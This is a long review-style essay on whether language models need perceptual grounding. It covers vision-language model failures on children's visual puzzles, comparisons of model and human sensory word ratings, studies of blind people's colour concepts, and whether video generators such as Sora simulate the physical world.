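A grounding theorist can reply that text teaches models about the visible world only because people with eyes and hands wrote it. This is historically true, and Chalmers accepts it. But a theorist who makes this reply abandons much of what the theory predicted about machines. A person can use a map to plan a route through a city they have never visited, although somebody had to survey the streets. If models can use other people's perception in the same way, they don't each need senses of their own.

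The reply that models mainly borrow perception from human writers also fits poorly with the evidence on which texts helped. If it were right, text about visible things should help most. Han and colleagues had a language model label samples of their data, and it marked only 3.7 per cent of the code as describing anything visual. Yet models pretrained only on code were among the best at vision-centric tasks, alongside models pretrained only on writing about art or food. A defender could say that programming and maths grew out of counting and handling objects. Nobody can test this by comparison, because no text exists by authors who never had senses. If the reply covers every possible text, it also can't predict which models will reason well.

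Cheng and colleagues also had a text-only model write fictional scripts about events that nobody had seen. Training on these scripts raised the audio-visual reasoning average by 7.70 points, four fifths of the gain from the original scripts. The model that wrote them had learned from human text, so their grounding still came indirectly from human writers.

These results don't settle whether such models understand what words mean. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar structures inside different models are not enough to show that they represent reality. Bender and Koller could accept every score above and still deny that a text-only model connects the word "dog" to actual dogs.

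The reply is strongest for details that people rarely write down, because a model can learn from text only what someone has put into words. Few captions record the exact angle of a chair or the distance between two cups. Han and colleagues' models also needed some training on images before they could answer questions about pictures.

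## Where vision-language models fail at seeing and spatial reasoning

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested had usually perceived the facts in a video but failed to combine them. On other tasks, models fail at perception itself, and images can hardly ground a model's words if the model can't make out what they show. For example, a vision-language model may answer university-level questions about a picture but be unable to tell where each of two crossing lines ends.

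Ordinary picture questions are a poor test of seeing, because models can answer many of them from the text alone. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that models could score 42.9 per cent on the university-level test MMMU without any pictures. In 2024, researchers began to publish tests that depend more on sight. MMVP uses pairs of photographs that the vision encoder CLIP represents as almost the same, although people immediately see how they differ, for example in whether a dog faces left or right. *Vision Language Models Are Blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) used simple drawings to ask whether two circles overlap, how many times two lines cross, or which letter in a word has a ring around it. The models of the time often got such questions wrong.

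SpatialEval, also from 2024, gives a model the same maze, map or grid as a written description, an image, or both. The models often did worse with the image than with the description, though a person would usually prefer the image.

### Puzzles for children

Chen and colleagues drew their question types from children's textbooks and tests of visual development. BabyVision has 388 questions of 22 types. One picture shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, each joined by a winding line to a coloured bin, and the model has to say which item goes in which bin. Other questions ask how many blocks are in a stack when some are hidden, or which piece fills a gap in a pattern. Sixteen adults took the whole test, as did the leading models of January 2026:

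| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following curves through crossings | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 0.0 |
| Mazes | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 8.3 |
| Counting blocks in a 3D stack | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 9.1 |
| Finding two identical patterns | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Working out the rule in a series | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 19.1 |
| All 22 types | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 14.2 |

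Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models scored below the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The children came from a single school and answered only 20 questions, so matching models to exact ages is unreliable. But the gap between the models and adults on the full test is far too large to be due to chance.

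The gap had nearly closed by July 2026, at least in reported scores. When Kimi announced its K3 model that month, it published results in which Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5 per cent on BabyVision, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9 and Kimi K3 85.7. But these models could write and run Python code while they worked, which the January models apparently could not. With code, a model can enlarge a corner of the picture and look again, or trace a line pixel by pixel, which solves the puzzle without anything much like seeing.

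Kimi's table gives BabyVision scores only with Python, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from better vision. Other rows suggest that Python helps a great deal. On ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual questions, Claude Fable 5 solved 23 per cent without Python and 46 per cent with it, counting a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On PerceptionBench, Kimi's in-house test of basic visual perception, no model scored above 59.7 per cent. Kimi gives no human score for that test, so it is unclear how far the models are from human performance, but they evidently have plenty of room to improve.

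To test whether models see more than they can put into words, Chen and colleagues asked image generators to draw their answers onto the picture, for instance by tracing the path through a maze. The best of them, Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3 per cent of 280 questions, and none of the three generators solved any of the mazes. These were different models working on a subset of the questions, so their scores can't be compared with the other models' scores, but they give little reason to think that having to answer in words was the main obstacle.

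### Early and late abilities

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested 230 models on core knowledge, psychologists' term for the basic grasp of objects, space and other people that children have early and that later thinking is supposed to build on. Their 1,503 questions cover 12 abilities, which they ordered by Jean Piaget's stages of child development. Some questions test object permanence, the knowledge that things continue to exist when out of sight, with a video of a ball disappearing under one of several cups. The cups then change places, and the model has to say where the ball is.

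| Ability, from early to late | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 88.1 | 52.9 | 57.0 |
| Intuitive physics | 91.5 | 58.8 | 75.5 |
| Seeing what another person sees | 92.0 | 43.1 | 55.2 |
| Understanding intentions | 82.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 |
| Mechanical reasoning | 87.7 | 77.5 | 85.1 |
| Using tools | 91.9 | 96.9 | 98.2 |

People did well on all the abilities, while these two models did poorly on the early ones and about as well as people on most of the late ones. Larger models were better at the late abilities, but size helped much less with seven of the nine early ones, and larger models were worse at taking another person's viewpoint.

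The order of difficulty was close to the reverse for seven of the 30 models in the main table. QVQ-72B, for example, scored 83.3 per cent on taking another's viewpoint and 30.7 per cent on understanding intentions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date.

Correct answers did not always show understanding either. Li and colleagues altered the pictures for 45 questions so that each question had the opposite answer. One original picture shows a bridge that appears to narrow with distance, and the correct answer is that it is equally wide all the way. A model that has merely learned what people say about such pictures will give the same answer when the bridge really does narrow. Many models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions.

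### From the picture to the answer

These failures could occur because the vision encoder discards details before the language model receives them. Or the language model might receive the details but not use them, or have everything it needs but never start to reason. The distinction matters for grounding because only the first case would mean that the model never perceived the details.

*Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds to the evidence that vision-language models often fail at visual tasks even when they can learn the reasoning involved. It introduced 179 visual puzzles and games for training models by reinforcement learning. On four of them, the researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with images alone and another with images plus a written description of the same scene. The descriptions helped on all four. On a puzzle about finding the longest path, the copy trained with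 images alone made little progress, while the one that also had descriptions quickly came close to a perfect score.

A written description may make a puzzle easier by listing exactly the facts that matter. The model tested was also small and from an older generation. The experiment doesn't show whether the encoder lost the layout of the puzzle or the language model failed to use it.

MMVP is the most direct evidence that encoders lose visual detail, because its makers chose the pictures by how the encoder represents them. If the encoder gives two photographs nearly the same vectors, the language model has very little information to tell them apart, however well it reasons. Training with a loss computed only on text makes such gaps likely. Kan and colleagues got better results by adding an image loss, which also suggests that ordinary training leaves out some visual information.

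Chen and colleagues explain many BabyVision failures in a similar way. They think models put continuous shapes into words that are too coarse to capture them, whereas a person would just compare the outlines. For example, when Gemini 3 Pro had to find the piece that would fill a gap, it described the candidates in phrases like a "shoulder" and a narrow "neck", then chose the wrong one. This explanation seems plausible, but a model's written reasoning is weak evidence about its encoder, which may have preserved the outline.

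### Details that the language model does not use

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods for reading answers directly out of a vision encoder did much better on visual tasks than the full vision-language model built around it. The encoder's output contained the necessary detail, but the language model did not use it. This fits the "vision laziness" that the Meta researchers found in models that had trained for longer on text alone.

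Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, approached the problem by asking what changes when reinforcement learning makes a model better at visual reasoning. They used three measures. For vision, they counted the questions a model got right with the picture and wrong with a black image in its place. For the use of vision in reasoning, they counted maths questions it got right both with the picture and with a written description of it. The last measure was maths in plain text. The scores before and after reinforcement learning, for three families of models, were:

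| Model family | Vision | Using vision in reasoning | Maths in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 47 → 42 | 55 → 61 | 78 → 78 |
| MMR1 | 44 → 50 | 46 → 54 | 60 → 62 |
| Revisual | 40 → 35 | 56 → 59 | 81 → 88 |

Only the use of vision in reasoning improved in all three. After training, the models also directed more attention to image tokens while they reasoned. When the researchers copied only the middle and late layers of each trained model into its earlier version, the use of vision rose by three to five points. Early layers do most of the simple visual processing, so those in the earlier version were apparently already passing on visual information that its later layers did not use well.

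The measures have flaws. A model that gets better at guessing without the picture will score lower on vision even if it sees as well as before. The measure for using vision requires two correct answers to a maths question, so it can rise because the model has become better at maths. That can hardly explain OpenMMReasoner's six-point rise, because its score on text-only maths did not change. But the differences are small, and a further experiment that froze some layers during training gave less clear results. Freezing the late layers lowered the score for using vision by only two points.

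### When the reasoning does not start

Vision-language models can do worse on a problem when they receive it as a picture of text than when they receive the text itself. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats in seven models. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.56 per cent of the school maths problems in GSM8K when it received them as text, but 30.71 per cent when it received them as images. The average length of its answers fell from 618 characters to 32 because it stated a number without writing out the steps.

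The paper's title attributes the problem to reading, and the results across all seven models give that some support. Sun and colleagues sorted 4,195 wrong answers by type. Calculation errors rose from 11.1 per cent of mistakes on text to 16.7 per cent on images, possibly because models misread digits, while the share of knowledge errors hardly changed. Presentation also affected accuracy. A handwriting-style font caused the largest drops, and most models did much worse when the image was less than half its original size.

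For Qwen3-VL-8B on GSM8K, though, the title seems to have it backwards. Sun and colleagues also had the model transcribe the text in the image, then gave it the transcript as an ordinary typed question. It solved 94.77 per cent, slightly more than with the original text, so it could read the problems almost perfectly but failed to reason about them when they were presented as images.

Retraining the model led to the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues used self-distillation, collecting the model's own solutions to typed problems and training it to produce them when given the same problems as images. When they froze the vision encoder and trained only the language model, accuracy on images rose from 30.71 to 92.72 per cent. The encoder had therefore already been supplying enough information. Training only the encoder also worked, with accuracy reaching 85.29 per cent, perhaps because the encoder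 learned to produce vectors that triggered the same reasoning as typed text.

This failure is specific to some models rather than common to machine vision. GPT-5.2 scored 95.83 per cent on the typed problems and 96.51 per cent on the images. On questions about scientific papers, nearly all the models did better with images of the pages than with the extracted text, probably because they had trained on many such pages.

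Missing reasoning cannot explain most of the BabyVision results either. Chen and colleagues ran the models at their highest reasoning setting, and GPT-5.2 still scored only 34.4 per cent. The largest Qwen3-VL model gained less than three points from reasoning at length. In the core-knowledge tests, too, reasoning models did no better than their ordinary counterparts on ten of the 12 abilities. A short explanation of the concept behind the question did help in those tests, raising average accuracy by more than 6 per cent with the pictures unchanged. So some of those failures occurred because the models did not apply knowledge they had.

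The causes therefore differ by task. When models fail on typed problems shown in an image, a prompt to reason or a little training may be enough to fix the failure. Failures to follow a line or match an outline seem more likely to come from visual detail that the model loses or doesn't use. Nobody has yet worked out how much each contributes to failures on BabyVision.

### Never grounded, or able to reason without good sight?

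A defender of grounding can use these failures to explain why the pretraining experiments found no broad gain in reasoning. If a model trained on images still cannot follow a line across a page, it can barely see, and its results don't show what real perception would add. On this view, the theory is still untested. LeCun, who never expected much from image tokens, could make the same argument.

Defenders of grounding theories can reasonably explain the lack of broad gains by saying that models with such weak vision were never grounded. But this explanation undermines much of their case that reasoning without grounding has a ceiling. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8 per cent on MMMU and about half that on BabyVision, a set of children's puzzles. GPT-5.2 solved nearly every school maths problem but failed two thirds of the children's puzzles. If these models were never grounded, they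 learned to do all that mathematics and science without grounding.

The claim that vision-language models were never grounded is also too strong, because they can pick out horses, which is what Harnad's theory requires for grounding the word "horse". A short-sighted person who can't follow a thin line on a map still knows what a horse is. The abilities the models lack, such as tracking a hidden ball or working out what someone across a table can see, are closer to what Bisk and colleagues expected a learner to get from acting in the world. Theories that require a body are therefore less affected by these results than theories that require only perception.

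Across the 230 models, those with more core knowledge generally did better on public benchmarks. This seems to favour grounding, since it is what we would expect if reasoning is built on perception, but some correlation was likely anyway because a better-trained model tends to be better at nearly everything. Intuitive physics and taking another's viewpoint were exceptions. They barely predicted the other scores, although they are two of the abilities one would most expect to come from having a body and interacting with objects and other people. Object permanence and the understanding of space, which are supposed to be the foundation for later abilities in children, were also only weakly related to most of those abilities in the models.

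The evidence better fits the view that models can learn to reason without sight, at least about mathematics and knowledge that people have written down. It is much less clear for spatial reasoning, where training on images brought a small gain even on questions asked in words. The rise in BabyVision scores during 2026 may even mean that performance on visual tasks depends on reasoning, with models that had become good at reasoning and programming using those skills to compensate for poor visual perception. Running the newest models on the same puzzles without Python would be an inexpensive way to test this.

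## Whether visual training makes a model's concepts more human

Grounding theories are mainly about concepts. Harnad wanted to know how the word "horse" gets its meaning, and a model could learn something about what "horse" means from pictures without doing any better on a reasoning test. To test how human a model's concepts are, psychologists ask people and the model to rate thousands of words for qualities such as colour, touch, movement and emotion, then compare the two sets of ratings.

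### Rating words by sense and movement

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) took its human ratings from two existing collections. The Glasgow Norms cover qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is and how easy it is to picture. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience a thing through each of six senses (the usual five plus awareness of the inside of the body) and through actions with each of five parts of the body.

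The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 nearly the same instructions. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked to what extent "human beings" experience each thing. The test therefore measures a model's knowledge of human experience, which could have come from training on text.

For each quality, they ranked 4,442 words by the average human rating and by each model's rating, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On emotion and other qualities not tied to a particular sense, the median correlation was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4. On the senses and movement, it was 0.35 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4. Both models matched people almost perfectly on how pleasant a word is, but on actions of the foot and leg the correlations were only 0.38 and 0.58.

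The published version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), added two Google models. Like the earlier version, it tested whether a model's answers match an individual person's as closely as another person's do. GPT-4 met this standard on all seven non-sensory qualities, four of the six senses and two of the five body parts. The other three models did not meet it on any sense or body part.

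Movement was the weakest area for the OpenAI models. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may seldom write about how they move, or that concepts of action may depend more on having a body. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, and only the second would support grounding theories.

### Whether images closed the gap

GPT-3.5 learned from text alone, while GPT-4 also learned from images. Agreement with human ratings rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4 on how visual a word is, and from 0.26 to 0.91 on how easy it is to picture. Xu and colleagues then measured how closely each of the 18 qualities is related to sight in the human ratings. The strength of that relationship explained 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5. It explained 26 per cent of the variation when they compared Google's Gemini, which had trained on images, with the text-only PaLM.

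That is weaker evidence for the selective-gain prediction than it looks, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images. GPT-3.5 also did very poorly on some of the visual qualities, which left more room to improve. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, performed about as well as GPT-4, and they cite this as support for their finding that models are weak on the senses. But DeepSeek-V3 is text-only, so its result also suggests that a model can reach GPT-4's level without training on images.

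Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, added GPT-4o, which handles audio and video as well as text and images. They had each model rate 3,611 words ten times. For comparison, they split the human raters into two groups of ten and correlated the groups with each other:

| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People with people |
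|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Inside of the body | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

GPT-4 improved far more on touch than on sight, and about as much on smell as on sight. If images had caused the improvement, sight should have improved most. Xu and colleagues would explain the gain in touch as transfer, since people learn about shape and texture through both eyes and hands, but it is harder to see what photographs teach about smell. GPT-4o had the widest range of inputs, yet it was clearly worse than GPT-4 on sight and no better on hearing. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models or how their training differed, so neither comparison isolates the effect of images.

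A third study, *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026), raises doubts about what the ratings measure. When GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model that also accepts images, rated how visual words are, its ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. The researchers then fine-tuned it on human ratings, with no pictures. This raised the correlation between how the model and people arranged words by similarity, across all the senses and movements, from 0.19 to 0.72. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings that covered only the senses raised it to 0.58 in English, and even improved the match on movement.

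Wu, Conde and colleagues conclude that targeted training can make a model's representations more grounded. But when they trained the model on questions and answers about the senses instead, its ratings hardly improved. This suggests that much of the gain came from learning how people use the rating scale. If so, some of the original gap was not due to a lack of sensory knowledge.

The comparison is cleaner when developers built the vision-language model from the text model. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, tested four such pairs on 1,400 questions they wrote, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, or which way the opening of a 7 faces after a 45-degree turn. People answered 86 per cent correctly. The vision-language model scored higher than the text model in all four pairs, but by only 2.3 points on average,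 and pictures were not its only additional training.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal vector for a word such as "small" was closer to "little" than to "big". Vision-language models did about as well as their text-only counterparts, or worse. BERT, a text model from 2018, had the best overall score, at 72 per cent. The one encouraging result for visual training was that CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions, did best on visual words, scoring 75 per cent against BERT's 70.

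### Brain scans and eye movements during reading

Ratings depend on the answers a model gives. In *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) avoided this by comparing models with people's brain activity and eye movements during reading. They used recordings from 52 adults who read 148 sentences from science and technology articles in a brain scanner with eye tracking.

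The researchers gave the same sentences, without pictures, to three matched pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When a model processes a word, its attention weights set how much it draws on each earlier word. The researchers used these weights to predict how often readers' eyes jumped back from one word to an earlier one, and how their brains responded about five seconds later. They fitted the predictions on four articles and tested them on the fifth.

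Across the whole cortex, visual training made practically no difference. The models in each pair differed by less than 0.002, and the researchers had treated anything under 0.01 as negligible. Readers' eyes jump backward when they reread something or connect it with what came before, and the vision-language models from Qwen and DeepSeek predicted these jumps slightly better than their text-only counterparts. The third vision-language model, Idefics2, showed no such advantage, but its developers had changed the underlying language model much less.

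To find out whether the content of a sentence mattered, Wu, Ma and colleagues averaged the Lancaster ratings for sight over the words in each sentence. They then fitted this equation for each reader:

D = α + β · V + γ · L + error

D is how much better the vision-language model predicts the brain's response to a sentence than the text model does. V is how visual the sentence is, and L adjusts for length. A positive β means the advantage of visual training grows as sentences become more visual. β was positive for the Qwen and DeepSeek pairs, though V explained only 2.0 and 2.8 per cent of the variation between sentences. β was also positive for a smaller Qwen pair, but that result could have been due to chance.

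Selective gain predicts this pattern, which appeared when the models were given only text. But the vision-language models had also trained on 225 billion to 1.4 trillion more tokens than their counterparts, including a lot of text, so the effect could again come from captions rather than pictures. Nobody has yet combined brain recordings with the blank-token control from *More Than Seeing*.

### What people blind from birth know about colour

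People blind from birth offer a natural test of whether concepts need vision. They know a good deal about colour, which John Locke thought they could not understand. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (Speed, Poort and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that blind children start using colour words at about the same age as sighted children, and that they know objects can have colours but events cannot. Blind adults know that orange is more like yellow than green, and they judge the similarity of verbs such as "sparkle" and "shine" much as sighted people do.

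Blind people can also reason about colours they have never seen. *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, by the cognitive scientist Sean Trott, describes a 2021 experiment by Judy Kim and colleagues. Blind participants agreed with one another less than sighted participants did about the colours of particular things. But when asked how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour, the two groups gave the same answers. Both knew that two bananas or two stop signs probably match and that two pairs of trousers may not. Some blind participants thought polar bears were black and explained that this would help the bears absorb heat. They were wrong about the fur, but the explanation was sensible, and a polar bear's skin is black.

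Nobody can touch, taste or smell a colour, so blind people have to learn about colour from other people. *Consensus Paper*, a survey of research on abstract concepts, describes colour for blind people as an abstract idea learned through communication. They learn some facts from direct statements, such as that fire engines are red, and others from which words tend to occur together. Kim and colleagues argue that blind people then use their understanding of causes to work out the rest. For example, a person who knows why stop signs are red can infer that the next one will be red too.

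Text-only language models show part of the same pattern. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) cites earlier findings that these models arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours and can learn to use spatial directions such as left and right.

Language does not fully replace sight. Blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. Blind people did not use colour to sort fruit and vegetables into groups, even though most could name the colours correctly. Under the selective-gain prediction, a learner without sight would miss these kinds of visual detail.

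The gaps don't seem to extend to reasoning. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, blind people show no sign of lacking conceptual knowledge in general, and they may even understand complicated sentences better than sighted people. This may be because the part of the brain that normally handles vision processes language instead. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one, became professor of mathematics at Cambridge. If abstract thought were built on visual experience, blind people shouldn't be able to do any of this.

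### Touch, hearing and movement

A grounding theorist can reply that blind people still handle objects, hear them and move among them, which a text-only model has never done. Speed and colleagues found direct evidence for this reply. They asked 17 people who had been blind from early in life and 17 sighted people to rate 100 Dutch nouns from 0 to 5 for each sense. As in the tests of language models, the question was how "people" experience each thing.

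The two groups gave similar ratings for sight, averaging 4.09 among blind participants and 4.36 among sighted ones, though the study had too few participants to rule out a small difference. Blind participants gave clearly higher ratings for touch, at 3.35 against 2.74. This difference appeared for food, musical instruments, fabrics and things with a strong smell, but not for animals, perhaps because few people handle animals such as alligators. Blind people had apparently learned from language how strongly things are associated with sight, but relied more on touch in their own concepts.

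The reply therefore works as a defence of grounding in general. Every blind person in these studies had other senses, so the studies don't test whether Chalmers's pure thinker is possible. But anyone who makes the reply gives up the claim that vision in particular is necessary, and vision is what developers have mostly added to language models. A theorist could still argue that the first sense matters most, and that images might do for a model what touch does for a blind person. That hypothesis is reasonable, but it predicts that a text-only model will benefit greatly from its first images, and the controlled pretraining experiments found almost no benefit on ordinary text.

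### More human concepts and better reasoning

Little evidence so far suggests that making a model's concepts more human makes it reason better. GPT-4 had more human concepts than GPT-3.5 and reasoned better, but it was stronger in nearly every way, so the comparison doesn't show that one improvement caused the other. GPT-4o is better than the original GPT-4 at mathematics, yet its sensory ratings were less human overall. BERT did best on sensory words, but it can barely reason by current standards.

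*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models rated nouns for qualities such as colour and emotion, and larger models matched people's ratings better. The best model reached a correlation of 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people.

The results were very different when the models had to produce associations themselves. Chlapanis and colleagues gave them 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. The researchers sorted the answers into sensory and bodily experience, feelings and inner states, social matters, and mere word associations, then compared how often models and people gave each kind of answer for each word. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, against an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. The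 models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger or generally stronger models were not reliably closer to people.

The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the human figures average over many people with different lives, while each model answered ten times, which is more like asking one person ten times. Even so, if good reasoning depended on tying abstract words to experience as people do, the stronger models should have come closer to the human pattern.

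Visual training can also improve answers without changing the concepts behind them. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) turned pictures into written descriptions and asked models questions about them. Some questions replaced a word such as "dog" with a broader category such as "mammal", so the model had to know that a dog is a mammal. In six of seven matched pairs, the vision-language model outperformed the text model it came from.

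But when Qin and colleagues asked directly whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The models in each pair also arranged categories internally in almost the same way, with correlations of at least 0.95. The vision-language models had become better at using knowledge that the text models already had. Practice may explain this, since vision-language models train on many questions about scenes. Qin and colleagues showed that most of the models could not answer well without the descriptions, so memorised answers are unlikely. But a model could still have learned from that practice how to search a scene for the thing a question is about.

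## The claim that video generators simulate the world

Nearly all the models in the previous sections learned to produce words, even when they trained on pictures. LeCun thinks a model learns about the world by predicting how it will change, and video generators come closer to doing that. They produce video from a text prompt, a starting image or both, and learn by reconstructing real footage. OpenAI argued in 2024 that video generators were on the way to simulating the physical world. If so, they should have acquired much of what grounding theorists say language models lack.

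### From noise to video

*Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), OpenAI's technical report on its generator Sora, describes the usual design. Raw video contains too many numbers for a model to process directly. Eight seconds at 24 frames per second and 1280 × 720 pixels contains about 530 million colour values. One network therefore compresses the clip in space and time, and a matching decoder can turn the result back into frames. Software then cuts the compressed clip into spacetime patches, each covering a small area for a short time, which the model processes as tokens.

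Sora's training resembles the image training in *Transfusion*. Software mixes random noise into the compressed clip, and the model learns to remove it using a text description. Transfusion estimates the noise and Sora estimates the clean patches, but the two tasks are nearly equivalent, because anyone who has the noisy clip and knows the proportions of the mixture can calculate one from the other.

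Suppose a video's description is "A dog runs behind a tree". If the video has only a little noise, the model just has to sharpen a dog that is already visible. When the video is almost all noise, the model has little besides the description to work from, so it has to learn what dogs, trees and running usually look like. Because good descriptions are so important, OpenAI trained a separate model to write detailed captions for all of Sora's training videos.

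To make a video, the model starts from patches of pure noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the prompt. It works on the whole clip at once, so the ending forms at the same time as the beginning. A physics engine, by contrast, calculates each moment from the one before. Sora could also extend a clip backwards, and OpenAI showed three videos with different beginnings that all led to the same ending.

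### Why predicting video might teach objects, depth and forces

The case for learning physics this way resembles Chalmers's argument about the subway, in which the shortest way to predict all the answers is to represent the map. When a camera moves sideways, nearby things shift further across the picture than distant ones:

shift = f × d / Z

When a camera moves sideways, an object shifts in the image by fd/Z, where f depends on the lens, d is how far the camera moves and Z is the object's distance. A lamp post 5 metres away therefore shifts ten times as far as a house 50 metres away. A model could memorise how thousands of separate streets look from a moving car, but representing distance would let it predict all of them.

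Objects and forces could emerge in the same way. If a dog runs behind a tree, a model that keeps track of the dog will better reconstruct the frames in which it reappears. A dropped ball falls about 0.3 metres in the first quarter of a second and 0.9 in the next, so a model that has learned about acceleration will place the ball more accurately than one that predicts a constant speed.

But training rewards these discoveries only as far as they reduce the error in the picture. A glass that breaks into the wrong pieces may add very little error, because the pieces fill only a small part of the frame. Some causes are also invisible. A full box and an empty one look the same until somebody lifts them. The argument makes it plausible that a video generator learns some physics, but experiments are needed to determine how much.

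### OpenAI's claim and its evidence

OpenAI concluded in February 2024 that scaling up video generators was "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". Elsewhere it called the ability to understand and simulate the real world an important milestone toward artificial general intelligence.

The evidence was a set of sample videos. As Sora's virtual camera moved, people and scenery moved consistently in three dimensions. People, animals and objects often persisted after something hid them or they left the frame. A painter's brush strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man left bite marks in a burger. When a prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora rendered the game's world and controlled the player. OpenAI had not built in anything specifically to handle objects or depth, and attributed these abilities purely to scale.

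OpenAI also admitted failures. Sora did not accurately model many basic interactions, such as glass shattering, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. OpenAI listed eating the burger as a success, but also said that eating did not always change the food correctly. It gave no success rates, so the samples show that Sora could sometimes do these things but not how often. The samples also had flaws. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, a commentary on the launch, describes a clip of pirate ships battling in a cup of coffee, where the cup's rim rises out of the waves after the camera moves past it.

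OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (September 2025) introduced the successor to Sora and described a fault in earlier video models. If a basketball player missed a shot, the ball might jump to the hoop anyway, because the models would distort reality to match the prompt. In Sora 2, according to OpenAI, the ball would bounce off the backboard. The fault may arise partly because a generator that shapes the whole clip at once can place the ball in the hoop first and then fill in the motion that gets it there.

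Six months later, OpenAI decided to close Sora. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), Sora was using a lot of computing power that the company wanted for other products. The app closed on 26 April 2026, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 24 September as the date for ending developers' access. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported a possible return. According to a summary by Yang Liang (2026) on the Chinese site DoNews, OpenAI was in talks to hand Sora to a film-technology start-up co-founded by Bill Peebles, its former head of research on Sora. The closure was a business decision and is weak evidence for or against the simulator claim. OpenAI told Axios that Sora's researchers would continue to work on world simulation, now for robotics.

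### What counts as a simulator

People use the word "simulator" for at least three achievements: producing footage that looks right to a viewer, correctly predicting what will follow from a given situation, and, most demanding, correctly predicting what would follow a particular action.

A video generator given a clip of a cup sliding towards the edge of a table can produce a convincing fall even if the real cup was moving too slowly to reach the edge. To predict what the cup will do, the generator has to get the speed and friction right. To predict the effect of an action, it also has to show what would happen if someone nudged the cup, caught it or tilted the table.

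World models in the strict sense predict the results of actions. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write such a model as a probability distribution:

p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

A world model takes the current state and an action, and predicts the next state, what an observer will see and the reward. An ordinary video generator has no separate input for the action. Its prompt may describe an action, but often describes the outcome too. For example, the prompt "a player missing a shot" already specifies that the ball won't go in, so the model doesn't have to predict it. In its Minecraft videos, Sora generated both the player's moves and their effects, so nobody could choose a move and test how the model responded.

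Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, call a model a "simulator" only if its predictions remain usable over many steps, change in a stable and sensible way when the action changes, and obey the laws of the domain. A model can meet one of these conditions without the others. For example, it might produce a smooth, coherent video that ignores the action, or respond to every action but show people walking through walls.

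### Interactive worlds

Google DeepMind's Genie models take actions as input. Google DeepMind (2024) trained Genie 2 on a large video collection and described it as able to simulate the consequences of any action, such as jumping or swimming. According to NeurIPS's conference talk summary, *Genie 3*, its successor ran in real time at 24 frames per second and stayed consistent for minutes. Users could also change the simulated world by typing, for instance to see what would happen under different conditions. The Decoder's *Google Deepminds Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reports that the simulation responds only to an agent's actions and has no information about the agent's goals. It also lists limits, including a restricted range of actions and unreliable results with several agents.

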